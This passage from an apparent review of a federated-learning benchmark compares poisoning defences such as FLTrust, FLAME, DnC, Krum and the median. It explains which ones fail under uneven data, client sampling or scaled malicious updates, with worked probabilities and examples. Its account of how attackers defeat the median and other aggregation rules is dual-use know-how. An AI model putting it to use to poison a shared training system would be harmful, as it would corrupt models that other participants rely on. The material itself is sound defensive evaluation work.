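FLTrust lived up to its reputation against model poisoning better than the other defences did, helped by trusted data with the same distribution as the clients' data. Data poisoning still succeeded against it almost half the time on CIFAR-10. DnC, which removes updates that are extreme along the direction in which updates vary most, also did well against model poisoning. FLAME was the most consistent across both kinds of attack. Norm bounding helped against model poisoning but barely reduced the success of data poisoning.

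Bucketing and centred clipping did much worse than in the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, and bucketing did worse than plain averaging in every column. The high malicious share may explain part of this, because in bucketing one malicious client corrupts its whole group. With 24 malicious clients among 50, about 73% of pairs include at least one, so most of the robust rule's inputs are corrupted. The figure is 37% with four among 20. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the task. The benchmark did not repeat each defence's original experiment, so it cannot show whether the published results were wrong or applied only to easier conditions.

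Uneven client data lowered accuracy more than the averages suggest. The next table shows accuracy under model poisoning on MNIST, with one training step per round, for the four defences that did best with even client data.

| Defence | Even client data | Uneven client data |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48%. Accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by about 1% with DnC and FLTrust. Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 malicious clients among 50, and the 48% setting had 24.

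The benchmark's ranking of attacks should also be read with care, because its averages include defences that do not limit the size of an update, and crude attacks can ruin those completely. On CIFAR-10, two crude attacks, random noise and sign reversal, lowered average accuracy to 50.3% and 54.2%, while Min-Max and Min-Sum lowered it to only 65.7%. The small-deviation attack barely worked, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small z that their formula produced. With four malicious clients among 20, the formula gives a z of about 0.16, whereas Baruch and colleagues used 1.

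### Client sampling, scaling and the baseline

Because every client took part in every round, the benchmark did not test random sampling, which sometimes gives attackers half the places in a round. With 30 malicious clients among 100 and ten picked per round, the probability of picking exactly k malicious ones is

C(30, k) × C(70, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up from k = 5 to k = 10 gives 13.8%, so a run of 200 rounds should include about 28 in which at least half of the chosen clients are malicious.

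| Malicious clients among 100 | Rounds with at least five malicious among ten | Expected number in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 5.1 |
| 30 | 13.8% | 27.7 |
| 40 | 36.1% | 72.3 |

Attackers can defeat the median if they send half of the updates in a round. With ten updates, the median of a parameter is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values. If five attackers send −100, the median lies halfway between −100 and an honest value. The 30-client row matches the tests by Zafar and colleagues, so the median was almost certain to fail against large updates in those tests. If the server had picked 50 clients per round, attackers would have made up half of them in only about one round in 100,000. At the tiny attacker shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, sampling helps the defender instead, because small rounds usually contain no attackers.

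Scaled updates can make a filter look better in two ways. They ruin rules that do not limit an update's size, and they make the malicious clients easier to detect. Suppose seven honest clients send +1 and three attackers reverse their updates and multiply them by five. The plain average is −0.8, so the model moves backwards. If the server limits every update to a size of 1, the average is +0.4 and the model still moves forwards, without the server trying to identify the attackers. If a test compares a filter only with plain averaging, all of the improvement will seem to come from the filter, although a simple size limit provides much of it.
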